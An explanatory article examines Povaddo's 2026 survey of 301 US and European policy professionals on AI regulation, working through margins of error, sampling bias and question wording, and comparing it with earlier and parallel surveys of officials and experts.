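# The 2026 Povaddo survey of US and European policy professionals on AI regulation

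## Who was surveyed, and what did they say?

In May 2026 Povaddo, an opinion research firm in St. Louis, Missouri, published an artificial intelligence (AI) survey of 301 public policy professionals in the United States and Europe. Nine in ten respondents said that AI regulation is necessary, and most thought that governments were falling short. Four in ten US respondents called AI an existential threat. Strictly, that term means a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future, but people often use it for any very grave danger.

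This survey is what pollsters call elite research, in which they question people with some influence over decisions instead of the general public. The views of people who draft rules, lobby over them or advise on them may be an early sign of what governments will do, and companies will pay to learn them. Povaddo, which William Stewart founded in 2009, sells opinion research on both the public and policy elites to organisations that need to protect their reputation or deal with a regulator.

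### The panel

Povaddo draws its respondents from the Povaddo Panel, a pool of potential survey participants it launched in 2018. According to Povaddo (2026), the panel has grown to nearly 5,000 members worldwide, more than 2,000 of them in the United States. The firm does not say how many of the remaining members, who number fewer than 3,000, are in Europe. A sample of 301 equals about 6% of the panel.

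The members are policy professionals, also called "policy insiders" in the survey's publicity. Povaddo uses "policy professionals" to mean people who shape, influence or analyse public policy as part of their daily work. The definition is based on a person's work rather than their employer, so it appears to cover civil servants who draft rules, lobbyists who try to weaken them and think-tank researchers who write about them. Many members are former elected officials, including some who served in Congress, and they presumably qualify through their current work.

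Most respondents judge that governments are falling short, but they are not a sample of governments. Some may be criticising their own employer, and others an institution they lobby or used to belong to. The definition of a policy professional also doesn't require any knowledge of AI. It covers people who work on farm subsidies or hospital funding as well as those who negotiate technology law, so the results are best read as the opinion of policy professionals in general.

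Povaddo verifies each panel member individually to ensure what it calls "authenticity and quality", but does not describe the checks. Verification matters because the value of an answer depends on whether the respondent really works in policy. Even so, a panel of verified policy professionals can still differ from the profession as a whole.

### The answers

Nine in ten of the 301 respondents is roughly 270 people. That many people are more likely to agree on a general proposition than on any particular rule, and "regulation" can mean many things, including labels on AI-generated images, liability for faulty products, and tests of the most capable models before release. A European respondent could say yes and mean only that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law regulating AI according to risk, should stay in force, while an American could have state laws or a federal law in mind. The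 headline figure counts all of these as the same answer.

The result on government performance is even less precise, because "most" could mean any share above half. Respondents who said governments are falling short probably meant that they are doing too little, but some may have meant that the rules are bad. The result also depends on which government the question was about. A German official could be judging the German government or the EU, and an American could be judging Congress, the White House or a state legislature.

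The four-in-ten figure on existential threat covers only the US respondents, so it does not support the claim that four in ten policy professionals overall hold this view. Povaddo's release does not say how many of the 301 respondents were American. If half were, four in ten would be about 60 people; if 200 were, it would be about 80. The headline gives no European figure, so readers cannot tell whether the Americans were more or less alarmed than the Europeans.

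All of these figures are rounded. Povaddo's PR Newswire release of 3 May 2026 describes the study but gives no results, question wording or sample size. *Povaddo Launches Public Policy Omnibus* (2026), a Daily Research News trade-press article of 20 May, does not give any of these either. Both list the effect of AI on the labour market and the risk of misinformation among the survey's subjects, along with regulation and "existential concerns".

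The field dates are also missing, but the release shows that Povaddo was already selling the finished report on 3 May, so the interviews must have ended before then. Government actions later in 2026 cannot have influenced the answers.

Povaddo offers a summary of "select key findings" on its website and sells the complete 38-page report for $500. This is ordinary practice for a commercial pollster, but it means that the firm chose which findings to publicize, and it has reason to prefer striking ones. A headline based on the summary may be accurate and still give a poor idea of the other answers, including any that conflict with it.

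### What Povaddo was selling

The release of 3 May mainly announced the Povaddo Panel Omnibus, a survey in which several organisations each buy a few questions and split the cost of reaching the respondents. A client can put its questions to 200 policy professionals in the United States, 200 in Europe, or both. Five questions cost from $4,500 for one region and from $8,000 for both. For that price, Povaddo advises on the wording, collects the answers and delivers the overall percentages and results for the main subgroups within two weeks. The firm planned three rounds for 2026, the first starting on 15 June.

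Povaddo presented the AI survey alongside this product to illustrate the "distinctive insights" the panel could deliver. It called the survey a "thought leadership" study, a marketing term for research a firm publishes under its own name to show its expertise. The release names no outside sponsor, so there is no sign that an AI company or a campaign group paid for a particular answer. But Povaddo had its own commercial interest in the results. Stewart, its president, said in the release that many senior managers want to measure their organisation's reputation among "this elite audience", and a survey showing that the audience holds strong views on a prominent subject is a good advertisement for access to it. The firm also has a commercial reason to be careful, since clients paying for accurate readings of policy opinion would have little use for a panel known to produce bad ones. These incentives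 don't settle whether the questions were fair, which depends on their wording.

The samples of 200 per region come from the shared survey, so they don't show how the 301 respondents to the AI study were split between regions. The AI study was completed six weeks before the first round of the shared survey began.

A second, easier mistake is to confuse the 2026 survey with Povaddo's 2024 AI survey, which also had 301 respondents. The figure appears in both Povaddo's announcement of the 2024 results and the coverage by CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives. The two surveys differ as follows.

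| | 2024 AI survey | 2026 AI survey | Povaddo Panel Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 301 | 301 | 200 per region in each round |
| Where | Worldwide | United States and Europe | United States, Europe or both |
| Purpose | Study of opinion on AI | Study of opinion on AI | Questions bought by clients |
| Result on regulation | 82% said AI needs more government regulation | Nine in ten said regulation of AI is necessary | None; the first round began on 15 June 2026 |

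The two exact percentages in circulation therefore come from the older survey, in which 82% supported more regulation and 68% found their country's current laws insufficient. An article that quotes either figure next to the number 301 is describing what policy professionals thought in 2024.

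## How much can 301 policy professionals tell us?

A different set of 301 respondents would have given slightly different answers, so every result in the survey could be a little off by chance. Pollsters describe this with a margin of error, which is how far chance alone could move a result. Povaddo's release gives no margin, but readers can calculate the textbook figure from the sample size.

### The textbook margin

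The standard formula for a percentage is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure. The formula multiplies it by 1.96 because about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

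The result on regulation is 90% of 301 respondents. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/301), or 0.0173, which gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 87% to 93%.

The result on existential threat is less precise because it comes only from the US respondents, an unknown share of the 301, and because results near 50% vary more by chance than results near 0% or 100%. If there were 150 US respondents, the standard error would be √(0.24/150), or 0.04, and the margin of error would be about 7.8 points, for a range of 32% to 48%. The margin would be 6.8 points with 200 US respondents and 9.6 with 100.

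Comparisons between regions are even less reliable, since chance affects both regions' results. If 150 Americans and 150 Europeans answered, and about 40% of each group called AI an existential threat, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 11 points, so a ten-point difference could be due to chance.

### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The formula is meant for a probability sample, in which the pollster knows every person's chance of selection. Such a sample starts from a list of all or almost all of the population, such as every residential address in a country (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). Nobody keeps a list like that for policy professionals, so Povaddo cannot have drawn its panel at random from the whole profession. The panel is best treated as opt-in, meaning a pool of people who agreed to take surveys.

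Even if Povaddo had invited panel members at random and everyone had replied, the 3.4-point margin would measure only how well the 301 respondents represented the panel, not how well the panel represented the profession.

Under AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), pollsters can publish a margin of error for an opt-in sample if they explain and validate the model behind it. Otherwise, they must state that they offer none. AAPOR (2016) applies the same formula to 1,000 interviews, gets 3.1 points, and warns that this is too small for many and perhaps most surveys of people. Any such margin also depends on the results being roughly unbiased, meaning that the sample does not lean consistently in one direction. Povaddo was right not to print "±3.4" without explanation, but a plain statement about the type of sample would have helped readers.

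Even good probability samples have wider margins of error than the simple formula gives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults from a probability-based panel. The formula gives a margin of at most 2.7 points for a sample of that size. But the researchers weighted the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matched the country on age, education and other traits. Weighting makes results more variable, which raises the margin to about 3.5 points.

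Povaddo has no census of policy professionals that it could use to weight its sample. It could weight respondents to match its own panel, but that would preserve any imbalance in the panel. If it left the answers unweighted, the calculated margin of error would stay small only because Povaddo had not tried to correct the sample.

Past polls give some idea of how large the remaining errors can be. A correct 95% margin should fail about one time in twenty, but *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) cites an AAPOR review in which 55% of 2020 US election polls missed by more than their stated margin. It also describes a proposal, based on more than 4,000 state-level polls, to double the usual margin. Doubling would give Povaddo's figures margins of about 7 points for regulation and 16 for existential threat. This is a rough guide, because election pollsters also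 have to predict who will vote, while Povaddo only asked for opinions.

Opt-in samples tend to do worse than probability samples on ordinary questions too. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* is based on a questionnaire that Pew Research Center gave to 29,937 US adults from three panels of each type. Pew surveyed the general public, so the ratio in the title may not hold for a small professional panel. But the study does show that a large sample cannot make up for how a pollster finds respondents.

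Survey statisticians combine bias and sampling error as √(bias² + standard error²), and Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend that pollsters report a "total margin of error" based on the largest value this combined error could take. Suppose the regulation result is 5 points too high because of who answered. The combined error would be 5.3 points with 301 respondents and 5.0 with 3,010, so ten times as many interviews would reduce it by only 0.3 points.

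### Who may be missing

To appear in the results, respondents had to join the panel, receive an invitation and complete a questionnaire about AI. People who care about AI had more reason to finish it than people who work on pensions or fisheries. Pollsters can limit this effect by leaving the subject out of the invitation, but Povaddo does not say in its release whether it did so or how many people it invited.

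A campaigner for stricter rules and a lobbyist for an AI company would both have a reason to answer, so greater interest in AI does not always mean greater support for regulation. The direction of the bias is hard to guess because it depends on which group is more common in the panel. It is easier to predict for existential threat, since people who think AI could end humanity are likely to be interested in a survey about it, and the results would probably overstate how common that view is.

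The mix of jobs creates a similar problem. Lobbyists, officials and analysts probably have different views of regulation, and Povaddo's release does not give the share of each. Even if it did, readers could not tell whether the sample was balanced, because nobody knows the shares in the profession as a whole.

The term "Europe" raises the same problem. Policy work clusters in capitals, and Brussels has a large community that works on EU law. If most of the European respondents came from Brussels, London and Berlin, the survey would be a poor guide to opinion in Warsaw or Lisbon. An English-only questionnaire would further skew the sample towards people in international work. In its disclosure rules, AAPOR asks pollsters to state the languages they offered and any quotas they set, which would help readers judge how well the sample represents Europe.

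Surveys of other elite groups show how much the source of respondents can matter. JUST Capital (2026), a US nonprofit that surveys opinion on corporate behaviour, questioned investors about AI in two rounds. The first group included members of a charitable foundation and guests at its event, while a recruitment firm supplied institutional investors for the second. JUST Capital warned that comparisons between the rounds were only "directional".

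About nine in ten respondents called regulation necessary, which leaves about 30 who did not. So whatever the mix of respondents, most people in any group larger than about 60 must have supported regulation, whether the group was Americans, lobbyists or officials. This doesn't hold for smaller groups. If only 20 respondents were government officials, it's possible that none of them called regulation necessary, and the overall result would still be nine in ten.

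### An easy statement to accept

Question wording can produce agreement even in a perfect sample. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes acquiescence bias, some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* attributes part of the apparent belief in false claims to this bias.

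Policy professionals are probably less prone than the public to agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. Pew notes that this bias is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. Povaddo's respondents read policy arguments as part of their job, and the firm ran its 2024 survey online. The 2026 question on regulation may not have used an agree/disagree format.

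The statement that AI must be regulated is also easy to accept because it doesn't specify the kind of rule, the regulator or the cost, so respondents can agree without giving anything up. They can also want regulation while being fairly pleased with AI. In 2024, Povaddo found that 82% of respondents wanted more regulation and 86% thought AI was generally moving in the right direction, so at least two-thirds must have held both opinions.

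Broad statements can win majorities on opposite sides of an argument. In 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 US adults with arguments for and against AI regulation. RCR Wireless, in *University of Maryland survey found that support for AI regulation crosses party lines*, reported that 59–69% agreed they did not want to stifle innovation, while 77–84% agreed it was better to prevent harms than react to them. Even at the lowest figures, at least 36% agreed with both. A poll that asked about only one of these arguments would have found a majority for that side.

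People's answers can change sharply when a question mentions a policy's downside. In January 2003, Pew asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. A comparable question on AI might be whether respondents would still want mandatory testing if it delayed useful medical software by a year. Probably fewer than nine in ten would say yes.

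Pew recommends making people choose between alternative statements. This stops them from agreeing with everything, but their answers then depend on which alternatives the pollster names. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy. Domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%. The war on terrorism was part of foreign policy, so logically the broader option should have attracted at least as many people, but respondents reacted to the specific option they were given.

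The same could happen if Povaddo replaced "regulation" with a licence for powerful models, a new agency or a ban on certain uses. A survey of 215 US computer science professors by Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University suggests how answers might divide. Newsio reported that 37% chose a new federal agency as the best regulator, 22% a global organisation or treaty, and 16% Congress. Three-quarters picked one of these, but none won a majority. Forced choices don't always divide respondents this way, though. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), most US likely voters chose mandatory standards over a deregulatory approach.

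Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In a December 2008 Pew survey, 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. If Povaddo asked about jobs, misinformation and existential concerns before asking respondents to rate governments, they may have given harsher ratings than if the ratings had come first.

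Publishing the questionnaire would settle much of this. Povaddo did so for its 2024 survey. Under AAPOR's rules, pollsters should disclose the exact wording of any question whose results they report, along with any earlier material that might have influenced the answers.

### Could a skewed panel produce nine in ten?

Despite these problems, a specialist panel is a reasonable way to study policy professionals, because an ordinary poll would almost never reach them. If one adult in 500 worked in policy, a pollster would need to question 150,000 random adults to find 300 of them. Registers of lobbyists and directories of officials would allow random samples of parts of the profession, but they would miss many analysts and advisers, and busy people often ignore survey requests from strangers.

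Povaddo's identity checks are a further advantage, because opt-in surveys of the public attract people who invent answers to collect rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 people who had taken an online survey in 2024 and found that one in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

But checking names did not solve the problem there. Mercer's team asked respondents for their name and address and looked them up in a national voter file. Before the check, 7% of the sample had answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. Among people whose details matched the file, the share was 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents had given details that matched, possibly someone else's.

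Povaddo's checks could well be better than Mercer's, because Povaddo verifies members of a small professional panel, while Mercer's respondents came from a large online marketplace. Verified members can still answer carelessly, though, and this would affect the two headline results differently. If 12% of respondents had said yes to everything, removing them would lower support for regulation only from 90% to about 89%. The existential threat figure, if it came from a yes/no question, would fall from 40% to about 32%.

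Defenders of the survey can also argue that a nine-to-one result is too lopsided for a skewed panel to explain. One test is to assume that true support among policy professionals is only 60% and calculate how uneven participation would have to be to produce the nine-to-one result.

Take a profession of 1,000 people, of whom 600 think regulation is necessary and 400 do not. To end up with 270 supporters and 30 others, a pollster would have to hear from 45% of the supporters but only 7.5% of the rest. Supporters would have to be six times as likely to take part. The general calculation divides the odds in the sample by the odds in the profession:

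(0.90/0.10) ÷ (0.60/0.40) = 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6

Since "nine in ten" is rounded, the exact factor could differ. It would be about 5 if the survey result were 88% and nearly 8 if it were 92%.

Interest in AI alone probably wouldn't make supporters of regulation six times as likely as others to take part. Suppose a fifth of policy professionals follow AI closely and all of them want regulation, while the rest are evenly split. True support would again be 60%. For the survey to show 90%, close followers would have to make up 80% of the sample, which would mean they were 16 times as likely to take part as their colleagues. This assumes that all close followers want regulation, but some presumably work for companies that would prefer fewer rules.

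The table applies the same calculation to both headline results. It shows what the true share would be if people who gave the headline answer were more likely than others to take part in the survey.

| How many times as likely to take part | True share if the survey found 90% | True share if the survey found 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 86% | 31% |
| 2 times | 82% | 25% |
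| 3 times | 75% | 18% |
| 6 times | 60% | 10% |

Combining these problems doesn't overturn the regulation result either. If 12% of respondents had said yes to everything and real supporters had been twice as likely to take part, true support would still be about 80%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most policy professionals in the places Povaddo reached would say AI regulation is necessary. The calculation doesn't show how many would support a particular law. That uncertainty comes from the question, so it would remain even if every policy professional in both regions had answered.

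A modest imbalance in the panel could distort the existential threat figure much more. Four in ten US respondents held that view. If people who hold it were twice as likely to take part as those who don't, the true share among US policy professionals would be 25%. If they were half as likely, it would be 57%.

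## Were policy professionals already asking for regulation before 2026?

Policy professionals were asking for AI rules at least five years before Povaddo's 2026 survey, and they already doubted that governments would write good ones. Pollsters surveyed technology policy specialists in 2021, US local officials in 2022 and 2023, and Povaddo's own panel in 2024. Most respondents supported regulation each time, so the nine in ten who called it necessary in 2026 were not just reacting to recent events. Whether support grew is harder to tell, because the respondents and questions changed from one survey to the next.

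### 2021: hopes for AI, doubts about governments

Clifford Chance's *Our Relationship with AI* (2021) reports a survey that the law firm commissioned with the advisory firm Milltown Partners. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,023 technology policy professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany between 24 June and 9 July 2021. They worked in government departments, elected politics, campaign groups, think tanks, universities, technology companies and elsewhere. YouGov put the AI questions only to the 639 who had a specific interest in AI, so these respondents were probably better informed about AI than Povaddo's.

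Respondents were surveyed more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when the AI Act was only a proposal. Of these, 66% expected AI to do society more good than harm, while 22% expected the reverse. In a word-choice exercise, 79% picked "opportunity" over "threat", but only 58% picked "ethical" over "unethical".

Most respondents (78%) also considered the ethical use of AI a priority for new legislation or regulation, although only 33% considered it a top priority. Cybersecurity (94%) and data privacy (92%) ranked higher. Majorities also supported specific proposals: a register of high-risk AI systems (85%), a notice telling users when they are dealing with an AI system (82%), mandatory audits (61%) and rules on training data (57%). This suggests that respondents supported more than the general idea of regulation, though YouGov did not ask them to weigh these rules against their cost.

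Respondents had less faith in the governments that would make the rules. Only 33% agreed that countries were likely to get AI regulation right because AI's benefits would give them an incentive to succeed, and 47% disagreed. Clifford Chance took this to mean that a third were confident in rule-makers, but confidence could have been higher, because someone who trusted regulators for a different reason might have disagreed with the statement.

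Of all respondents, 67% thought regulation would be ineffective because companies would find ways around it, as did 72% of those who worked in government departments. Some people tend to agree with statements in surveys, which may have inflated these figures. But this tendency should also have raised agreement that regulation would be so prescriptive that it harmed innovation, and only 31% agreed with that. Respondents seem to have worried more about weak rules than about excessive ones.

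Opinion also varied a lot by country.

| Share who agreed in 2021 | US | UK | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do society more good than harm | 57% | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| Companies will find ways around AI regulation | 76% | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| New rules are likely to be effective against job losses from automation | 29% | 23% | 55% | 44% |
| New rules are likely to be effective on privacy and data | 41% | 36% | 54% | 56% |
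| Competitive advantage in AI matters more than addressing its negative effects | 21% | 29% | 52% | 52% |

British and French respondents were equally optimistic about AI, but the French were more than twice as likely to think that new rules could deal with job losses. The share who agreed that countries would get regulation right ranged from about 20% in the UK and the US to 56% in France. Povaddo's 2026 result on government performance could therefore depend heavily on which European countries its respondents came from.

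In the 2021 survey, 70% of respondents expected AI to have a significant or moderate impact on the "existential risk posed by humans losing control". In 2026, four in ten US respondents called AI an existential threat. The lower figure doesn't show that alarm has faded, because a person can expect AI to have a moderate impact on a risk without calling AI a threat to humanity.

Clifford Chance and Milltown Partners both advise companies on regulation, and in their report they urge businesses to engage with policymakers before the rules take shape. Like Povaddo, they stood to gain from interest in their results.

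### 2022 and 2023: US local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence of a change in opinion comes from a narrower group, local elected officials in the US. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared 524 officials surveyed in spring 2022 with 504 surveyed a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, in November 2022.

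CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys state and local officials, drew both samples at random from officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. This method is sounder than Povaddo's because a pollster can compile a list of elected officials, but not of policy professionals in general. The officials who agreed to take part may still have differed from those who declined.

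The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The standard error of that 18-point difference is about 2.9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The agree/disagree format may have inflated both figures, but CivicPulse used it in both years, so it would not easily explain the rise.

Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, though the difference between their increases was not statistically significant. A change in the party mix can't explain the overall rise, because Republicans, the less supportive group, made up 55% of the first sample and 59% of the second. That change alone would have lowered overall support slightly.

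Officials also became gloomier about the long term. CivicPulse asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 would be positive or negative. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Before answering, a random selection of officials read a reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100, but this had no statistically significant effect on their answers.

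Answers to the rest of the questionnaire changed less. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how officials expected AI to affect particular areas, such as jobs or surveillance, between 2025 and 2050. When they estimated answers for officials who had said "I don't know", instead of counting them as neutral, their combined measures did show that officials expected fewer broad benefits and more broad harms in 2023. The evidence for growing pessimism is therefore weaker than the 20-point rise in negative views suggests.

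Support for particular policies did not change significantly either. Across both years, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% supported bias audits of AI used in hiring. Officials may have become more favorable to regulation in general without increasing their support for specific rules. But each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so about 170 people answered each one per year. With samples that small, chance alone could produce a change of about ten points, so the researchers could easily have missed a smaller real increase.

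These officials were not specialists, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Most thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers. Still, the study shows that support for regulation among people in public office can rise sharply within a year. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, though the researchers could not rule out other events.

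### 2024: Povaddo's worldwide survey

Povaddo ran an online survey about AI between 28 March and 18 April 2024. It paid for the study itself and worked with Potash Global Strategy, a Brussels-based firm. The 301 respondents came from Povaddo's panel, as in the 2026 survey, but they were from around the world rather than only the US and Europe. William Stewart, Povaddo's president, called it the first survey of global policy professionals on AI. Clifford Chance had surveyed similar people three years earlier, but only in four countries.

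As in 2021, respondents were optimistic about AI and wanted more rules. Povaddo found that 82% wanted more regulation, 86% approved of AI's direction, and 78% thought its potential benefits outweighed its potential risks. Many respondents presumably saw regulation as a way to manage a technology they welcomed.

The 68% who found their country's laws insufficient were judging whether those laws protected the community, the environment and business. Since 82% wanted more regulation, at least 14% wanted it without calling current laws insufficient. Some of them may have been unsure about current law, or wanted rules for a purpose the question about laws didn't cover.

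Most respondents expected AI to help the economy, education, physical health and the environment. They were more likely to expect harm to global security, democracy, personal freedom and journalism, and they were divided on the workforce, mental health and public safety. Most viewed AI companies positively, but about 44% thought the companies were not taking data security and privacy seriously, according to CIO Dive.

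In its release, Povaddo says respondents from developing countries placed more hope and trust in AI on many measures than those from developed countries. It doesn't give figures, say how many respondents came from developing countries, or say whether they were less keen on regulation.

Few seem to have expected quick action. About a quarter thought proper legislation would take three to four years to come into effect, and about another quarter thought it would take longer, so roughly half did not expect it to be in effect by the spring of 2026. Most respondents to the 2026 survey judged that governments were falling short, and many of their colleagues had predicted this delay.

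### Did opinion harden by 2026?

Support for regulation in Povaddo's surveys went from 82% in 2024 to about 90% in 2026. To check whether chance could explain the difference, one can combine the sampling error of both surveys:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/301 + 0.90 × 0.10/301), or 0.028, which is 2.8 percentage points. The 8-point difference is about 2.8 times as large. If the true shares were equal, random samples would differ by at least this much only about four times in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 13.5 points.

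Rounding makes the result slightly less certain. If "nine in ten" means 88%, the difference is 6 points, or 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. If it means 92%, the difference is 10 points, or 3.7 standard errors. Either difference is unlikely to be due to chance, at least if the samples were effectively random.

It is also reasonable to argue that opinion really changed, because Povaddo drew both samples from its own panel and any constant bias would largely cancel out in the difference between the results. For example, if the panel always attracted people who favour regulation, both figures would be too high, but the change between them could still be about right.

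This argument fails if the bias changed, which could have happened when the survey went from covering the whole world to covering only the United States and Europe. Suppose a third of the 2024 respondents came from other regions and 66% of them wanted more regulation, compared with 90% of the Americans and Europeans. The overall result would have been 82%. Limiting the next survey to the United States and Europe would then have raised it to 90% without anyone changing their mind. If half had come from other regions, 74% support there would have produced the same result.

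The wording probably matters as well. In 2024, Povaddo reported the share who thought AI needed *more* government regulation. The 2026 headline gives the share who thought regulation was *necessary*. A person who thinks the existing rules are about right would agree with the 2026 statement but not the 2024 one.

In 2024, 18% of respondents, or about 54 people, did not say that AI needed more regulation. If 24 of them, fewer than half, thought that the existing rules were necessary and sufficient, 90% of the sample would already have called regulation necessary in 2024. The wording alone could therefore account for the whole difference. Both explanations could also apply, each accounting for part of it.

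Even an identical question might have meant something different two years later. The AI Act became law in June 2024, about two months after the interviews for the first survey ended. A European who asked for more regulation that April may have wanted that law. The Act might therefore have reduced European demand for more regulation while support for regulation in general stayed the same or rose.

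Surveys of local officials and Povaddo's respondents put support at 56% in 2022, 74% in 2023, 82% in 2024 and 90% in 2026. Only the 2022 and 2023 figures come from the same kind of people answering the same question, so the later increases may partly reflect differences in who was asked and what they were asked. Such differences can be large. In 2021, 78% of technology policy specialists called the ethical use of AI a legislative priority, but the 22-point drop from that figure to the 2022 one is not evidence of a real collapse in support, because the specialists and the township officials are such different groups.

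All three surveys found doubts about governments, but they provide even less evidence on whether those doubts grew, because each measured something different. The 2021 respondents predicted whether countries would get regulation right, those in 2024 judged their own country's laws, and those in 2026 judged how governments were doing.

Povaddo could settle part of this by publishing the 2024 results for the United States and Europe alone. If 150 of the 301 respondents came from those regions, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points, just small enough to detect an 8-point rise. With only 100, it would be slightly more than 8 points, too large to detect it. The questions would still differ in wording unless Povaddo asked the 2024 question again.

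## Do other surveys of experts and officials agree?

Experts in other surveys also think governments are struggling to keep up with AI. It is less clear whether they want more regulation, mostly because few researchers asked them. Four recent studies cover foreign policy experts, US national security officials, specialists in AI risk and people who work on European AI policy. None used Povaddo's panel, so the results give some idea of whether the panel's members are unusual. In a fifth survey, AI researchers answered questions about the pace of development.

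### Who answered

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, surveyed the group most like Povaddo's. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR emailed its own members and those of the Council of Councils, which links foreign policy institutes around the world. Most respondents were not AI specialists. On a five-point scale, 39% rated their familiarity with AI's technical development at four or five, compared with 73% for international relations. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 5% in Europe, 41% were 65 or older, and 12% worked in national government.

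Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed a smaller group with more government experience. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says they included former under secretaries, retired generals and people still serving in the US government. Unlike most CFR respondents, 93% had dealt with AI policy in their work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

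The other two studies used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a questionnaire more than once. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the larger one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw how the whole panel had answered, along with the anonymous explanations, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

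Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panel member to sway the others, and the explanations help people who misread a definition correct themselves. But repeated rounds can't make up for experts who never joined. They also make the final answers less independent, because everyone has read the same arguments. Agreement among the 272 panel members is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered separately.

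Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The first two routes produced 826 invitations and 163 participants, a response rate of 20%. If those 163 are among the 272 participants, the other 109 came through the form or the networks, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them.

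*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements over policy instead of producing a consensus. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. In total, 29 people responded, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, and only 12 took part in both. The researchers admitted newcomers to the second round and did not show the panel the full results of the first, so the study was closer to two linked surveys than to a panel revising its answers. Each round included five people from the European Commission or Parliament, but only two people from industry answered in the first and one in the second.

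### Is more regulation needed?

The result closest to Povaddo's comes from IST's survey report *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), in which 93% of the 42 experts who completed the cybersecurity section favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI. This is a more specific commitment than calling regulation necessary, since it rules out voluntary standards and specifies the risk. IST describes a "strong consensus" that mandatory regulation is necessary, but the 93% represents only 39 of the survey's 111 respondents (35%). The 69 who did not complete the section may well have agreed, but the figure does not cover them.

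CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire is almost entirely about what respondents expect to happen by 2035 and has no question on whether they want more rules. A respondent who expects weak governance might regret it, welcome it or have no strong feelings about it.

Saeri and colleagues came closer by asking who was responsible for dealing with each risk. For most risks, the median rating for governments, regulators and standards bodies was four or five out of five, where five meant "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI scored just as high. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm, so a high score for governments implies that they should act, but not necessarily by passing a law.

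Each expert on the panel also rated the risks under two scenarios. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", only five risks stayed above 10%. For example, the average for competitive dynamics, a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, fell from about 17% to 7%.

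These experts evidently thought that ordinary precautions would help a great deal. But the second scenario did not specify regulation, so some of them may have imagined companies acting voluntarily. Saeri and colleagues call for regulation, liability and mandatory insurance in their conclusion, though they did not ask the panel which measures would work.

In 2024, as the AI Act was about to become law, the experts consulted by Ojanen and colleagues broadly agreed that whether European rules stayed useful would depend more on how they were implemented and enforced than on their scope or technical detail. Europeans who share this view might call regulation necessary and mean only that the authorities applying the existing law need more staff and money.

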